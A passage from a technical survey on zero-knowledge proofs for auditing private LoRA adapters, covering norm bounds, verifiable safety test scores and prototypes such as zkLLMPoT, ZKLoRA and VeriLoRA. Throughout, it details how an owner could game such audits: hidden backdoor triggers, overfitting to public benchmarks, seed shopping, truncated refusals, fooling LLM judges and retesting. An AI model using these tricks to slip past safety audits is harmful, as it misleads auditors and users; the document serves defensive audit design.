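Let N be the squared norm. The owner has to prove that N is at most τ² without revealing N. Numbers in a finite field have no natural order, so the owner proves that τ² − N is a non-negative integer. A lookup on its digits would do this. Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues (2025), in *Armadillo*, instead use Lagrange's theorem that every non-negative integer is a sum of four squares. The owner finds integers that satisfy

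τ² = N + a₁² + a₂² + a₃² + a₄²

and proves this equation. In the example above, N = 50. If τ² is 57, the difference is 7, which is 2² + 1² + 1² + 1².

If τ² is 40, no such integers exist, but the owner can cheat by using the field's arithmetic. Modulo 97, the numbers 9, 2, 1 and 1 work, because 50 + 81 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 137 = 40 + 97. The owner can cheat even more effectively by choosing B carefully. If B is the column (1, 22), then BᵀB = 1 + 484 = 485 = 5 × 97, so the computed norm is zero whatever A contains.

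Range checks on every entry of B and A prevent this, as in a forward-pass proof, and the four extra numbers need them too. Checking a random sample of entries isn't enough, because a single oversized entry can make the sum wrap around, as Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) point out in *RoFL*. If all entries are 16-bit integers, the entries of G and H stay below about 2⁴² and N below about 2⁹², so a 255-bit prime leaves plenty of room. With a 31-bit prime and 8-bit entries, G and H still fit but the products of their entries do not, so the owner has to split those 256 products per matrix into smaller digits.

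This computation can stay exact once the owner has rounded B and A to integers, whereas a forward pass needs rounding at almost every step. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a vector of length 1 with d entries is multiplied by 2^λ and each entry is rounded, the new length is within √d/2 of 2^λ. The matrix B has 65,536 entries, so √d/2 is 128. At a scale of 2¹⁶, the error is at most about 0.002 in the original units.

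Writing B̂ and Â for the rounded matrices, the error in the product is

‖BA − B̂Â‖_F ≤ ‖B − B̂‖_F ‖A‖_F + ‖B̂‖_F ‖A − Â‖_F

If both matrices have norm 10, this is about 0.04. The owner can lower the proven limit by that amount, or deploy the rounded adapter so the proof covers the weights in use. With both matrices scaled by 2¹⁶, the limit on the integer N becomes 2⁶⁴τ².

### Norm proofs in federated learning

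Proofs much like this already exist for federated learning, in which many devices (clients) train a shared model without handing over their data. Each client sends an update, which is a vector of changes to the weights, and in the secure version the server learns only the sum of the updates. A malicious client could hide a very large update in that sum, so each client proves that its update is small. The usual measures of size are the L2 norm, which is the vector equivalent of the Frobenius norm, and the L∞ norm, which is the largest absolute value of any entry.

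In RoFL, each client commits to every entry separately. For an L2 limit, the client also commits to the square of every entry and proves that the squares are correct and that the entries and the total of the squares are within range. These commitments make the messages large. ACORN (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) needs only one 256-bit commitment for the whole vector. It uses the four-squares method and replaces the strict range check on each entry with an approximate one, based on random combinations of the entries. The approximate check may be wrong by a factor of more than a million for long vectors, but this is acceptable because it only has to prevent wrap-around in a field of more than 2²⁵⁰ elements. Armadillo uses the same kind of check.

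In *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021), the clients check each other's updates. Each client splits its update and its proof into secret shares and distributes them to the others, who verify them together. The system can enforce any rule written as additions and multiplications, and it trained a small digit classifier with 100 clients in 2.4 seconds per round. *PINE* (2023) also proves that a vector secret-shared among several verifiers is within an L2 limit. These designs would suit a panel of auditors better than a single auditor.

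*Secure and Verifiable Data Collaboration with Low-Cost Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reduces the computation by enforcing the limit only approximately. Its system, RiseFL, takes the dot product of the update with each of k random vectors and checks the sum of the squared results, which is roughly proportional to the update's squared norm. With k = 1,000, an update at 1.2 times the limit will probably pass, and one at 1.4 times the limit will almost certainly fail. An auditor using this method would have to treat a limit of τ as one of about 1.4τ.

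| Design | Norm | Hidden entries | Client's time for the L2 check | Data sent per client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIFFeL, as measured by Zhu and colleagues | Any rule, here L2 | 10,000 | 161 s | 1,250 MB |
| RoFL, Lycklama and colleagues | L2 or L∞ | 262,000 | 157 s | 75 MB |
| ACORN, Bell and colleagues | L2 or L∞ | 273,000 | About 79 s | 0.5 MB |
| RiseFL, Zhu and colleagues | L2, approximate | 1,000 | 1.6 s | 0.4 MB |
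| Armadillo, Ma and colleagues | L2 and L∞ | About 16,000 | 2.1 s | 0.7 MB |

The times come from different machines, so they are only roughly comparable. ACORN's time is how much longer a training round takes with the check than without it. Under the same conditions, with 10,000 entries, Zhu and colleagues measured 161 seconds for EIFFeL, 47 for RoFL and 25 for ACORN.

Two adapted matrices of width 4,096 at rank 16 have 262,144 secret values, almost exactly as many as in the RoFL test. RoFL's time and data requirements grow in proportion to the number of values, so an adapter with 128 such matrices would need nearly three hours and 4.8 GB. At Armadillo's rate, the same adapter would take about 35 minutes on one processor thread. Ma and colleagues tested at most about 16,000 values and put language models out of scope because training them in a federated setting is generally impractical,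 a reason that doesn't apply to an owner who makes one proof about a finished adapter.

These systems limit the norm of a single hidden vector, not of a product of two hidden matrices. An owner could still use them unchanged by proving separate limits on the norms of B and A, since ‖BA‖_F is at most ‖B‖_F × ‖A‖_F. Doubling B and halving A changes the separate norms but not their product, so such rescaling doesn't affect the combined limit. This limit may be loose, but the owner can tighten it by first rewriting the adapter as BR and R⁻¹A for a suitable r × r matrix R, which doesn't change the model. With the best choice of R, the product of the two norms equals the sum of the singular values of BA, which at rank 16 is at most 4 times ‖BA‖_F. The trace method gives the exact norm, so it is better when a limit up to four times too high would matter.

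The auditor also has to choose τ. In RoFL, the server can train on public data to see how large an honest update is, or take the median size of the clients' updates. An auditor could use the first method by training a few harmless adapters.

Results from federated learning are less encouraging about what a norm limit achieves. Lycklama and colleagues found that an attacker with one client among 30 could plant a backdoor in a single round by making its update 30 times larger, and that an L2 limit prevented this. Attackers who took part in every round could still plant errors on rare inputs, such as sevens written in the European style. The limit works largely because the server averages each update with many honest ones, and an adapter is not averaged with anything. Recent federated systems also check more than size. *PRoVeFL* (2026) treats norm clipping alone as a weak rule and supports several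 stronger ones, and Lesaignoux and colleagues prove that the server excluded updates pointing in a different direction from the average. An auditor with one private adapter has no honest adapters to compare it with.

### How far a norm limit constrains the outputs

For a single layer and a fixed input x, the adapter changes the output by BAx, whose length is at most σ₁‖x‖. Some inputs reach this limit.

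Even so, a small adapter can have a large effect on one layer. Suppose W has width 4,096 and entries of typical size 0.02, and so a Frobenius norm of about 82. An adapter with norm 1 is then just over 1% as large. For a random x of length 64, Wx has length about 82 and BAx about 1. But if BA has rank 1, it acts on only one input direction, and an x of length 64 in that direction changes the output by a vector of length 64, nearly as long as the layer's normal output. Such an adapter could serve as a backdoor, because it barely affects ordinary inputs but strongly affects inputs that contain one chosen signal.

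With more layers, the changes can compound. Let f be a layer of the base model, f′ the same layer with its adapter, and x and x′ the inputs that reach it in the two models. The difference between the outputs splits into two parts:

f′(x′) − f(x) = [f′(x′) − f(x′)] + [f(x′) − f(x)]

The first part is the effect of this layer's adapter. Suppose its length is at most c. The second comes from the difference that earlier layers have already caused. If the layer can stretch a difference by a factor of at most K, this part is at most K times the earlier difference. Starting from identical inputs, the difference after L layers is therefore at most

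c(1 + K + K² + … + K^(L−1))

Take σ₁ = 0.01 and inputs of length 64, so that c is 0.64. The limits are then:

| Stretch per layer, K | After 8 layers | After 32 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 20 |
| 1.1 | 7.3 | 129 |
| 1.5 | 32 | 552,000 |
| 2 | 163 | 2.7 billion |

If the model normalizes its final vectors to length 64, two of them can differ by at most 128, which happens when they point in opposite directions. Any limit above 128 is therefore useless. With K = 2, the limit exceeds 128 after only 8 layers, and even with K = 1.1 it does so within 32 layers.

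For a transformer, the K that one can prove is always above 1. Each block adds its input back to its output, so the standard bound is 1 plus the bound for the block's own computation. Attention makes the second term large because its scores are products of two vectors that both depend on the input, and a small change to long vectors can change a score a lot.

Lowering τ doesn't solve the problem. To keep the final difference below 1 with K = 2 and 32 layers, σ₁ would have to be below about 4 × 10⁻¹², and an adapter that small would do nothing useful. The formula gives such a large bound because it covers the worst case, where the difference at every layer points in the direction that layer stretches most. Real differences usually grow much more slowly, so a small adapter may well be safer in practice, but only experiments can show that.

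The limit is more useful when the owner adapts only the last few layers. If only the last two of 32 layers have adapters, the sum has two terms, and with K = 2 the final difference is at most 1.9. If the adapter is spread through the whole network, the owner has to compare the two models' outputs on particular prompts to prove a meaningful limit, which again requires proving a forward pass.

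## Protocols for proving a safety test score

A norm bound on an adapter applied throughout the network barely constrains the model's answers, so an auditor who cares about the answers has to test them. The value of a proven test score depends largely on whether the owner knew the questions when it finalized the adapter.

### Commit first, then ask

A meaningful test follows an order called commit-then-challenge. The auditor announces the scoring rule, then the owner commits to the adapter. The auditor reveals the questions only after the owner has committed.

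*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., 2026) shows that certification schemes for private models can produce misleading scores when the model's owner knows the audit data in advance. In the attack, the owner forges its training data and then trains on it honestly, so every cryptographic check passes, including any check that the deployed model is the one the auditor tested. One model scored over 99% on the audit set and under 30% on fresh samples from the same distribution. Simple statistical comparisons of the training data with the audit data did not expose the forgery.

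In a review of nine published schemes, three were vulnerable and another three would be if the auditor used a public dataset, as their papers suggest. *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Kang, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the three not found vulnerable, in which the provider commits to an image classifier before receiving the test set.

As a remedy, Luck and colleagues require test data that is independent of both the model and its training data. Under this condition, they prove that a model that passes has the tested property on the whole distribution, up to a small error. They think a secure audit is unlikely if the test set is public, or if the auditor reuses it after the owner has learned much of it. This is a problem for safety testing because many collections of harmful questions are public.

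### The first verifiable evaluations

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) presents an evaluation protocol built on ezkl, which converts a model from a standard file format into equations for a proof. The provider runs the model over a dataset and makes one proof for each input. Every proof contains a hash of the hidden weights, so anyone can check that the same model produced all the answers. When the provider later serves the model, a user can challenge any answer, and the provider must prove that weights with the same hash produce it. This guards against a provider that tunes a model for safety, publishes the results and then serves the untuned version. The provider can make the proof well after giving the answer, because an ordinary run of the model already produces the data needed for the proof.

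Generating each proof took 3.1 seconds for an image network with about 20,000 weights and 2,781 seconds (46 minutes) for a small language model with 250,000 weights, which also needed a 219 GB proving key. Each of the language model's proofs covers one generated token, so a 100-token answer would take about 77 hours, although several machines could work on different tokens at once.

The benchmark in this design is public, and South and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could overfit a model to it, serve exactly that model and pass every check.

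*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZkAudit, a two-part protocol in which the model's owner commits to the data and weights before the audit. In the first part, the owner commits to its training data, uses public random bits to set the order of the examples, proves every training step and publishes a commitment to the final weights. In the second part, a user sends an audit function F, and the owner proves the value of F on the committed data and weights. F can be any computation, so it could be a safety test. The owner can decline an F that would reveal too much, such as one that outputs the training data.

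The first half, proving the training, is the more expensive. For MobileNet v2, an image classifier with 3.5 million weights, proving one training step on one image took between 47.5 and 328 seconds, depending on the numerical precision. The audits cost between $0.42 and $8,456. The cheapest audit estimated an item's rank in a film recommender's list to within 5 percentage points, using 600 random samples. Narrowing the margin to 1 point required 14,979 samples and cost $10.59. The most expensive audit measured how the recommendations would have changed under different training, which required proving two training runs.

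### How zkLLMPoT works

zkLLMPoT, which Liang and colleagues published in October 2026, drops the proof of training and keeps the commit-then-challenge order. Applied to a private adapter, it runs as follows.

1. The auditor fixes the scoring rule L and a range of acceptable scores. The owner turns the model's architecture and the rule into a public circuit, which lists all the equations the proof will cover.
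2. The owner commits to the adapter matrices B and A.
3. The auditor chooses the test sequences S and sends them.
4. The owner runs the model, computes the score v, and commits to v and to every layer's activations.
5. The owner proves the forward pass, working back from the score to the tokens.
6. The auditor accepts if the proof is valid and v is in the acceptable range.

The owner also has to fix the circuit before step 3. Otherwise, it could look at the questions and then pick a rounding scale or lookup table that raises its score.

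If the adapter is committed in step 2 and the sequences are chosen afterwards, the soundness theorem makes it practically impossible to prove a false v. But the theorem covers only the score on the sequences in S. The security definition of Luck and colleagues also requires a passing model to do well on the distribution the questions came from. A correct v can still be a poor statistical estimate of performance on that distribution, and this is much more likely than a false v.

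For safety, Liang and colleagues suggest the cross-entropy loss on a set of refusals or toxic texts:

L = −Σ log p(y | x)

Here x is a question and y is a reply that the auditor wrote. A low loss is good if y is a refusal, and a high loss is good if y is toxic. The paper also mentions summing a public function of the model's logits. It does not test either rule on a real adapter, and it notes that choosing the acceptable range for a new task requires calibration data for that task. As evidence that losses can distinguish models, it cites earlier experiments in which further training on biomedical text lowered the loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99. Those results concern subject knowledge, and differences in refusal behaviour may be larger or smaller.

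A total loss can also hide a few bad failures. Suppose one adapter has a loss of 0.5 on 297 questions and 20 on the other three, and a second has 0.695 on all 300. Both totals are 208.5, so no limit on the total can separate them. A better rule compares each question's loss with a threshold and counts the failures, which takes one extra range check per question. The choice of rule hardly affects the proving time, because the model's entire output layer accounts for at most 1.5% of it.

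Liang and colleagues give these figures for sequences of 512 tokens:

| Model | Committing to all weights | Proving | Checking | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 175 s | 58.8 s | 0.43 s | 17.0 MiB |
| Llama-1.1B | 138 s | 53.2 s | 0.42 s | 17.3 MiB |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 206 s | 42.4 s | 0.42 s | 19.9 MiB |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 171 s | 41.0 s | 0.41 s | 16.9 MiB |

For a model with 13 billion parameters, the proving time is 131 seconds.

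All these proving times are sums of separately measured operations on synthetic tensors, and combining the operations into a complete proof could add time. For models of up to 13 billion parameters, Liang and colleagues interpolated the times of the nonlinear operations from measurements at other sizes. They took their measurements on an A100 GPU with no other users, and saw slowdowns of up to 70 times when others shared it.

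Softmax accounts for 56% to 64% of the proving time for the smaller models, because attention compares every token with every earlier one. Proving time grows more slowly than model size, increasing by a factor of only 8.3 between 0.125 billion and 13 billion parameters.

Committing takes 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights. An adapter with 128 pairs of matrices at rank 16 and width 4,096 has about 17 million weights, so its owner could commit to it in about 2 seconds. Proving time would not fall in the same way.

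### Scoring replies inside the proof

Loss on a fixed reply takes the least computation of any score, but it measures only one wording. Suppose two adapted models each give the auditor's refusal a probability of 10%. Both get a loss of 2.3, even if one gives the remaining 90% to refusals in other words and the other gives it to harmful instructions. An owner who guesses the auditor's wording can also train the adapter to begin with that refusal and then answer the question. Testing the loss on toxic replies has a similar weakness, since the model may have learned to give the same dangerous information in different words.

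The auditor can instead ask for text that the model writes. South and colleagues prove each token separately, but Solberg's Sable proves a whole reply with one forward pass. In a transformer that generates text, each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so once the reply exists, the prover can feed in the question and reply together and get the model's scores for every next token at once. The prover then shows that each token was chosen correctly. With greedy decoding, the chosen token must have the highest score. With random sampling, a seed gives a number between 0 and 1, and the token probabilities divide that interval into segments. The chosen token must be the one whose segment contains the number. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the reply has 200, the greedy check involves 20 million scores, in addition to the forward pass.

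The owner must not choose the seed. If a model refuses a certain request only 20% of the time, an owner who can try 20 seeds has a 98.8% chance of finding at least one that produces a refusal. Sable derives the seed from a number that the client supplies, and an auditor could supply that number along with the questions.

The proof must also show that the reply is complete. By Solberg's account, Anthropic's FlashProve accepts a truncated reply as a valid shorter one, so an owner could keep "I can't help with that" and cut the instructions that followed. Sable also proves that the reply ended according to the stopping rule. FlashProve's default proof covers a single greedy token. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard than greedy choice, which may let an owner steer the reply somewhat towards a refusal.

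Once a reply is proven, the auditor can read it or run any judge on it, and nobody has to prove the judge's computation. But the auditor sees all the replies, and South and colleagues point out that these could help someone train a copy of the model. They describe an additional proof that takes the replies as hidden inputs and releases only the final score. This is simple for multiple-choice answers, but for generated code the owner would also have to prove what happens when the code runs. Secure hardware avoids the need for proofs, but the auditor has to trust the hardware. *Attestable Audits* (2025) used secure hardware to run three safety benchmarks on an 8-billion-parameter model.

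To keep the replies hidden and still score them by their meaning, the owner must also prove the judge's verdicts. *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) shows how to prove the output of a reward model, a language model that rates a reply with a single number. On one A100 GPU, a complete proof took 49.8 seconds for a judge with 1 billion parameters processing 256 tokens, and 206 seconds for one with 8 billion processing 512. Most of this time is spent proving that the computation used the committed weights. A good judge could therefore take longer to prove than the adapted model itself. The integer version of the judge differs slightly from the original. Across sets of 200 pairs of replies, the two versions gave the same reply the higher score between 93.5% and 99% of the time, with the lowest agreement on the longest texts.

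The proof in VRMaaS starts from the text's vectors, so it doesn't cover the conversion from text to tokens or from tokens to vectors. In a safety test, this gap would let the owner generate a harmful reply and show the judge a polite refusal. To rule this out, the owner has to prove that the judge read the committed reply. If both models use the same tokens, an equality check is enough. Otherwise, the owner has to prove the conversion from one set of tokens to the other.

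Liao and colleagues also tested relabeling a valid proof. With a generic inference proof, the verifier still accepted after they swapped the request identifier, the model commitment or the numerical settings, or replayed an old result. A safety certificate therefore needs to include the adapter's commitment, the scoring rule and the particular test in the statement that the owner proves.

A judge can give wrong verdicts even when a proof shows that it was run correctly. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested judges that mark answers as correct or incorrect, and found that many of them accept certain short generic strings, which it calls master keys, as correct answers. One judge, Omni-Judge, was right only 80% of the time on one benchmark and 68% on another. The paper did not test safety judges, but an adapter's owner who knows the judge in advance could search for similar weaknesses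 and train the adapter to exploit them. The auditor could make this harder by committing to the judge in step 1 and revealing its weights only with the questions.

### How many questions, and how many attempts

Suppose the auditor draws n questions at random from a large pool, and the adapted model fails on a fraction p of that pool. The model passes all n questions with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 5% when n = 300 and p = 0.99%. If the model passes all 300, the auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that it fails on less than about 1% of the pool.

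Waiwitlikhit and colleagues needed 14,979 samples for a margin of 1 percentage point because they used Hoeffding's inequality, which has to hold for every possible rate, including rates near 50%, where chance variation is greatest. Rates near zero vary much less by chance, so a test that allows no failures can use about 50 times fewer samples.

The table gives the number of questions needed for 95% confidence. The times assume one 512-token proof per question, estimated to take 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Questions with short replies would take less time.

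| Claim about the failure rate | Failures allowed | Questions | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 0 | 299 | 3.4 to 4.9 hours |
| Below 1% | 1 | 473 | 5.4 to 7.8 hours |
| Below 0.1% | 0 | 2,995 | 34 to 49 hours |
| Below 1%, with up to 20 attempts | 0 | 597 per attempt | 6.8 to 9.8 hours per attempt |

The last row is there because 95% confidence assumes a single attempt. An adapter that fails 1% of the time passes 300 questions with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. If its owner can retest the unchanged adapter on fresh questions, the chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.951²⁰, or 63%.

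The auditor can correct for this by making each attempt harder to pass. To keep the total risk at 5% over 20 attempts, each attempt can carry a risk of at most 0.25%, which takes 597 questions. Each doubling of the number of attempts adds about 69 questions per attempt. This works even if the owner adjusts the adapter after every failure, as long as the owner commits to the adapter before each new draw of questions. But someone has to count the attempts, which is harder than it may seem.

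- After step 3, the owner can work out its score before sending anything. If the score is bad, it can claim that its server crashed. The auditor therefore has to count an attempt from the moment it reveals the questions, and treat an abandoned test as a failure.
- A hiding commitment looks random, so nobody can tell whether two commitments contain the same adapter. The auditor has to count attempts by owner or by product.
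- An owner can also go from one auditor to another and publish only the test it passed. Preventing this requires a record that all the auditors share.

Deriving the questions from a hash of the commitment would remove the need for a live auditor, but it would let the owner privately change the random part of its commitment until the hash selected questions that its adapter passes. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) measured a related weakness in a system that saves time by proving only a random sample of a model's computation. When the sampling is deterministic, each attempt on GPT-2 takes 12.5 milliseconds. Trying a new set of safety questions would take longer, since the owner has to run the model on them, but it needs to make a proof only for the set that works. Using public random bits published after the commitment would prevent these repeated attempts, and ZkAudit already relies on such bits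 for its training order.

A judge's errors also loosen the bound on the failure rate. If the judge misses a fifth of harmful replies at random, 300 passes show only that the rate is below about 1.2%. The passes show very little about the rate if the owner has trained the adapter to write harmful replies that the judge misses.

The bound also applies only to the auditor's pool. Users who look for weak spots do not choose their questions at random, and a random draw will almost never contain a hidden trigger that the owner has trained into the adapter. Even at a 1% rate, a service that receives 100,000 harmful requests a day could still comply with up to 1,000 of them.

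### What the score gives away

In zkLLMPoT the auditor learns v exactly, and by choosing the right sequences it can use v to learn about the owner's training data.

Liang and colleagues propose a rule that measures the loss on one sequence, where an unusually low value suggests that the model saw the sequence in training. This works especially well when the base model is public, because the auditor can make the same before-and-after comparison as the LoRA-Leak attack. The auditor computes the base model's loss without the owner's help and gets a certified value for the adapted model from the owner's proof. A semi-honest auditor testing a clinic's adapter could add a patient's record to the test and learn whether the clinic had probably trained on it, without breaking any rule of the protocol.

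If the score is a sum, a minimum test size doesn't prevent the auditor from learning the loss on a single patient's record. The auditor can run one test with 300 sequences and another with the same 300 plus the record, then subtract the first score from the second.

The owner can reveal less by proving only that the committed v lies in the acceptable range, which takes one more range check. Each test then reveals one bit, pass or fail, whereas the number of failures among 300 questions can take 301 values, or about 8 bits. But an auditor who may change the limit between tests can halve the remaining range for v each time, reducing it to about a thousandth of its original width after ten tests. Capping the number of tests therefore protects the owner's data as well as the auditor's statistics.

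The owner sees the sequences before proving anything, so it can refuse a test that contains a patient's record. A rule that counts every abandoned test as a failure would penalize that refusal, so the owner and auditor need to agree beforehand on what the auditor may send and who settles disputes. Hiding the test from the owner with multiparty computation or encryption would remove this safeguard.

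## Prototypes that prove claims about LoRA adapters

Of the three prototypes specific to LoRA adapters, ZKLoRA proves that an owner correctly multiplied some inputs by its adapter, while VeriLoRA and Verifiable Fine-Tuning (VFT) prove that an adapter came from a declared training run. None of them proves a safety score or a norm bound.

### Proving only the adapter's multiplications

In a forward-pass proof, most of the computation goes into proving parts of the network that the adapter doesn't change. In ZKLoRA, Roy and colleagues avoid proving those parts by having the adapter's prospective user compute them in plaintext. An auditor could take the user's place.

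1. The user runs the public base model on its own prompts until it reaches an adapted matrix, which ZKLoRA calls a module.
2. The user computes Wx itself and sends the input x to the owner.
3. The owner returns BAx. The user adds it to Wx and continues to the next module.
4. After the run, the owner makes a zero-knowledge proof for each module, showing that the returned values equal BAx for its secret B and A.
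5. The user checks every proof and rejects the whole adapter if one fails.

Roy and colleagues tested this on six models. The input was only three sequences of five tokens, so each module received 15 vectors.

| Base model | Modules | Average weights per module | Setup per module | Proof per module | All proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 24 | 24,576 | 38.0 s | 31.6 s | 13 min |
| GPT-2 | 48 | 49,152 | 43.6 s | 34.9 s | 28 min |
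| Llama-3.2-1B | 32 | 26,624 | 37.2 s | 31.0 s | 17 min |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 163,840 | 57.4 s | 47.7 s | 25 min |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80 | 147,456 | 54.9 s | 46.9 s | 63 min |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 32 | 327,680 | 86.1 s | 73.7 s | 39 min |

The last column multiplies the proof time by the number of modules and leaves out setup, in which the software turns a module into equations and generates keys. If the owner has to repeat setup for every module, that adds 73 minutes for the 70-billion-parameter model. Checking takes 1 to 2 seconds per module, or at most about 160 seconds for all 80.

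Proving a module takes almost the same time for the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models because the proof does not involve the base model. The proof times roughly fit 28 seconds plus 1.4 seconds for every 10,000 weights, so much of the time is fixed overhead. For the largest model, each 46.9-second proof covers about 2.2 million multiplications, which an ordinary processor can do in milliseconds.

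Proof systems built for matrices are much faster than ZKLoRA, which takes 17 minutes to prove just the adapter of a 1-billion-parameter model on 15 tokens. Liang and colleagues estimate 53 seconds for the whole forward pass of a similar model on 512 tokens. The setups differ, but not enough to explain the gap.

A valid ZKLoRA proof establishes only that the owner computed BAx correctly. This is a weaker guarantee than the one Roy and colleagues describe, which is that the adapter works with its base model. If B is zero, the owner returns zeros and every proof passes, although the adapter does nothing. An adapter trained to remove refusals also passes. To learn anything about safety, the user has to judge the adapted model's output, which the user can see.

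Even that judgment requires the owner to commit to B and A before it receives the first input x, and the published steps don't include such a commitment. For any 15 linearly independent inputs and any 15 outputs, there is a matrix of rank at most 15 that maps each input to its output. Without the commitment, an owner with rank-16 modules could return any vectors it liked, then construct a B and A that match them, apart from rounding.

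The proofs would also not convince a third party, because only the user can tell whether the activations it sent came from running the base model on a real prompt. Roy and colleagues name commitments to these activations as the next step.

### Recovering the adapter from its answers

The proofs hide B and A, but the user also receives BAx in the clear, which is the leak that a forward-pass proof avoids by hiding the activations. At width 4,096, the user needs 4,096 linearly independent inputs. With these as the columns of a matrix X, the answers form Y = BAX, and the user can compute

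BA = YX⁻¹

For example, let BA have rows (1, 3) and (2, 6). The user sends (1, 1) and gets (4, 8), then sends (1, 2) and gets (7, 14). The inputs differ by (0, 1), so the difference between the answers, (3, 6), is the second column of BA. Subtracting it from the first answer leaves the first column, (1, 2).

A dishonest user can copy the modules without prompts. Because nothing checks that x came from the base model, the user can send a vector with a 1 in one position and zeros elsewhere and get back one column of BA. Each run queries all modules with 15 vectors each, so 274 runs are enough to copy every module of width 4,096. Rounding adds a small error, which the user can reduce by sending larger vectors.

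An honest safety test reveals nearly as much. With 300 questions of 20 tokens each, the owner returns outputs for 6,000 input vectors per module, which reveal all of BA if 4,096 of the inputs are independent. A cap on the number of answers low enough to prevent this would also rule out a test of that size. Even after only 1,000 independent inputs, the user knows exactly how BA acts on every linear combination of them, and this partial copy works well if most real activations lie close to one of those combinations.

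Once the user has BA, the user can add it to W and run the adapted model without the owner. The user can also factor BA into two thin matrices, which may differ from the original B and A but have the same product. The user therefore has the adapter, which the owner wanted to withhold until paid. The proof is still zero-knowledge, because BAx is part of the statement, which the proof isn't meant to hide. The proofs also help the user recover BA by guaranteeing that every equation is correct, so the owner can't protect the adapter by adding noise to its answers.

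### What a proof of training would add

A proof of training shows how an adapter was made, not how it behaves or how large it is, so it could support claims that are hard to test from outside. For example, a company could prove that its adapter was trained on a certain dataset, then prove separately that the dataset contains no records from a particular clinic. A proof of training might also help rule out hidden triggers, which random test questions miss. Training a trigger into an adapter normally requires examples that contain it, and an auditor might be able to check that the dataset has none.

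However, keeping an adapter private usually means keeping its training data private too, because anyone with the algorithm, random seed and data could rerun the training and get essentially the same adapter. A proof of training mostly replaces questions about the adapter with questions about the data. The auditor sees only a commitment to that data, so the owner has to prove each relevant fact about it separately.

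The answer may still be weak evidence of safety. Guo and colleagues broke refusals with 100 harmless examples, and the datasets that Luck and colleagues forged passed every cryptographic check. An owner can also train 100 adapters honestly, compare them in private, and prove only the run that produced its preferred adapter.

### Proving one training step

Each training step runs the model on some examples, works backwards from the loss to calculate how each adapter weight affects it, and adjusts the weights. The owner has to prove all of this for each of thousands of steps. Liang and colleagues report that Kaizen, a 2024 system for proving the training of neural networks, needed about 15 minutes per step for VGG-11, an image classifier. At that rate, 1,000 steps take 250 hours. Because proving each step takes so long, zkLLMPoT proves the outcome of training instead.

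Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) brought proofs of training to language models of up to 13 billion parameters with *VeriLoRA*. They first posted the system in August 2025 as zkLoRA, a name that differs from ZKLoRA only in capitalization.

Let X hold the inputs to an adapted matrix, one column per token, and let E hold the derivative of the loss with respect to each of the layer's outputs. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η is then

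B ← B − ηE(AX)ᵀ

A ← A − ηBᵀEXᵀ

where both right-hand sides use the old B and A. These are matrix products, so sumcheck can prove them. Most of the work lies in computing E. The owner has to work back from the loss through every later layer, including the frozen ones, and through the derivative of every softmax and activation function. VeriLoRA proves the derivatives with lookup tables, as it does the functions themselves.

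In tests on six models, the update took at most about 0.2 seconds to prove. For the largest model, the forward and backward passes each took roughly half of the remaining time. A training step therefore takes about as long to prove as two test questions of the same length.

| | Smallest of the six (LLaMA-3.2-3B) | Slowest of the six (OPT-13B) |
|---|---|---|
| Proving one step | 122 s | 249 s |
| Checking one step | 1.9 s | 3.7 s |
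| Computing the commitments | 156 s | 554 s |
| Size of the commitments | 136 MB | 233 MB |
| GPU memory, added up over all layers | 2.6 TB | 3.9 TB |

The program processes the layers one at a time, so peak memory stayed below 80 GB and fitted on one A100 GPU. Liao and colleagues don't report the size of the proofs separately. They put the slowdown at about three orders of magnitude, but their 3-billion-parameter model took 121.93 seconds with a proof and 0.89 seconds without, a factor of 137.

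The step they proved is simpler than most steps in real fine-tuning. It uses a single example, adapts only one matrix per layer (the value projection in attention) and applies plain gradient descent. Most fine-tuning uses AdamW, which also keeps running averages of the gradients. The proof doesn't cover how the owner selected the example.

The auditor also needs to know where training started. An owner who could choose the initial B and A freely could start from a harmful adapter, train it honestly for one step and produce a valid proof. In ordinary LoRA training B starts at zero, so the owner would only need to prove that the initial B is zero and that A came from a seed the owner didn't choose.

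Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, measured VeriLoRA again at different sequence lengths. Taotao Wang is an author of both this paper and the VeriLoRA paper. A step on a 13-billion-parameter model with 2,048 tokens took 327 seconds and needed at least 45 GB of memory, too much for a 40 GB card. Their percentages imply that a step on a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 38 seconds with 64 tokens and 253 seconds with 2,048.

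They also found that checking took 14% to 31% of the proving time. That would be at least 46 seconds for the 327-second step, whereas the original paper reports that every check finished in under 4 seconds. An auditor planning to check many steps should allow for the longer time.

Having a public base model would save the owner little time on long sequences. For the 7-billion-parameter model, opening the commitments to the fixed weights takes about 11.5 seconds per step at any sequence length. If the auditor evaluated the public weights itself, the owner would save about 30% of its time with 64 tokens but under 5% with 2,048. Lookups take another 27% to 39% of the owner's time, and some seem avoidable. For example, VeriLoRA uses a lookup to prove that one matrix is the transpose of another, although swapping the row and column variables in the matrix's extension gives the transpose directly.

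### Committing to the data and combining the steps

VeriLoRA proves the arithmetic of each step but not which data was used. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* presents a more complete design, in which the owner first hashes every training example together with its label, source, licence and preprocessing. The owner then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single value, the commitment, remains. To show that an example belongs to a dataset of 200,000, the owner needs only about 18 other hashes, one for each round of pairing.

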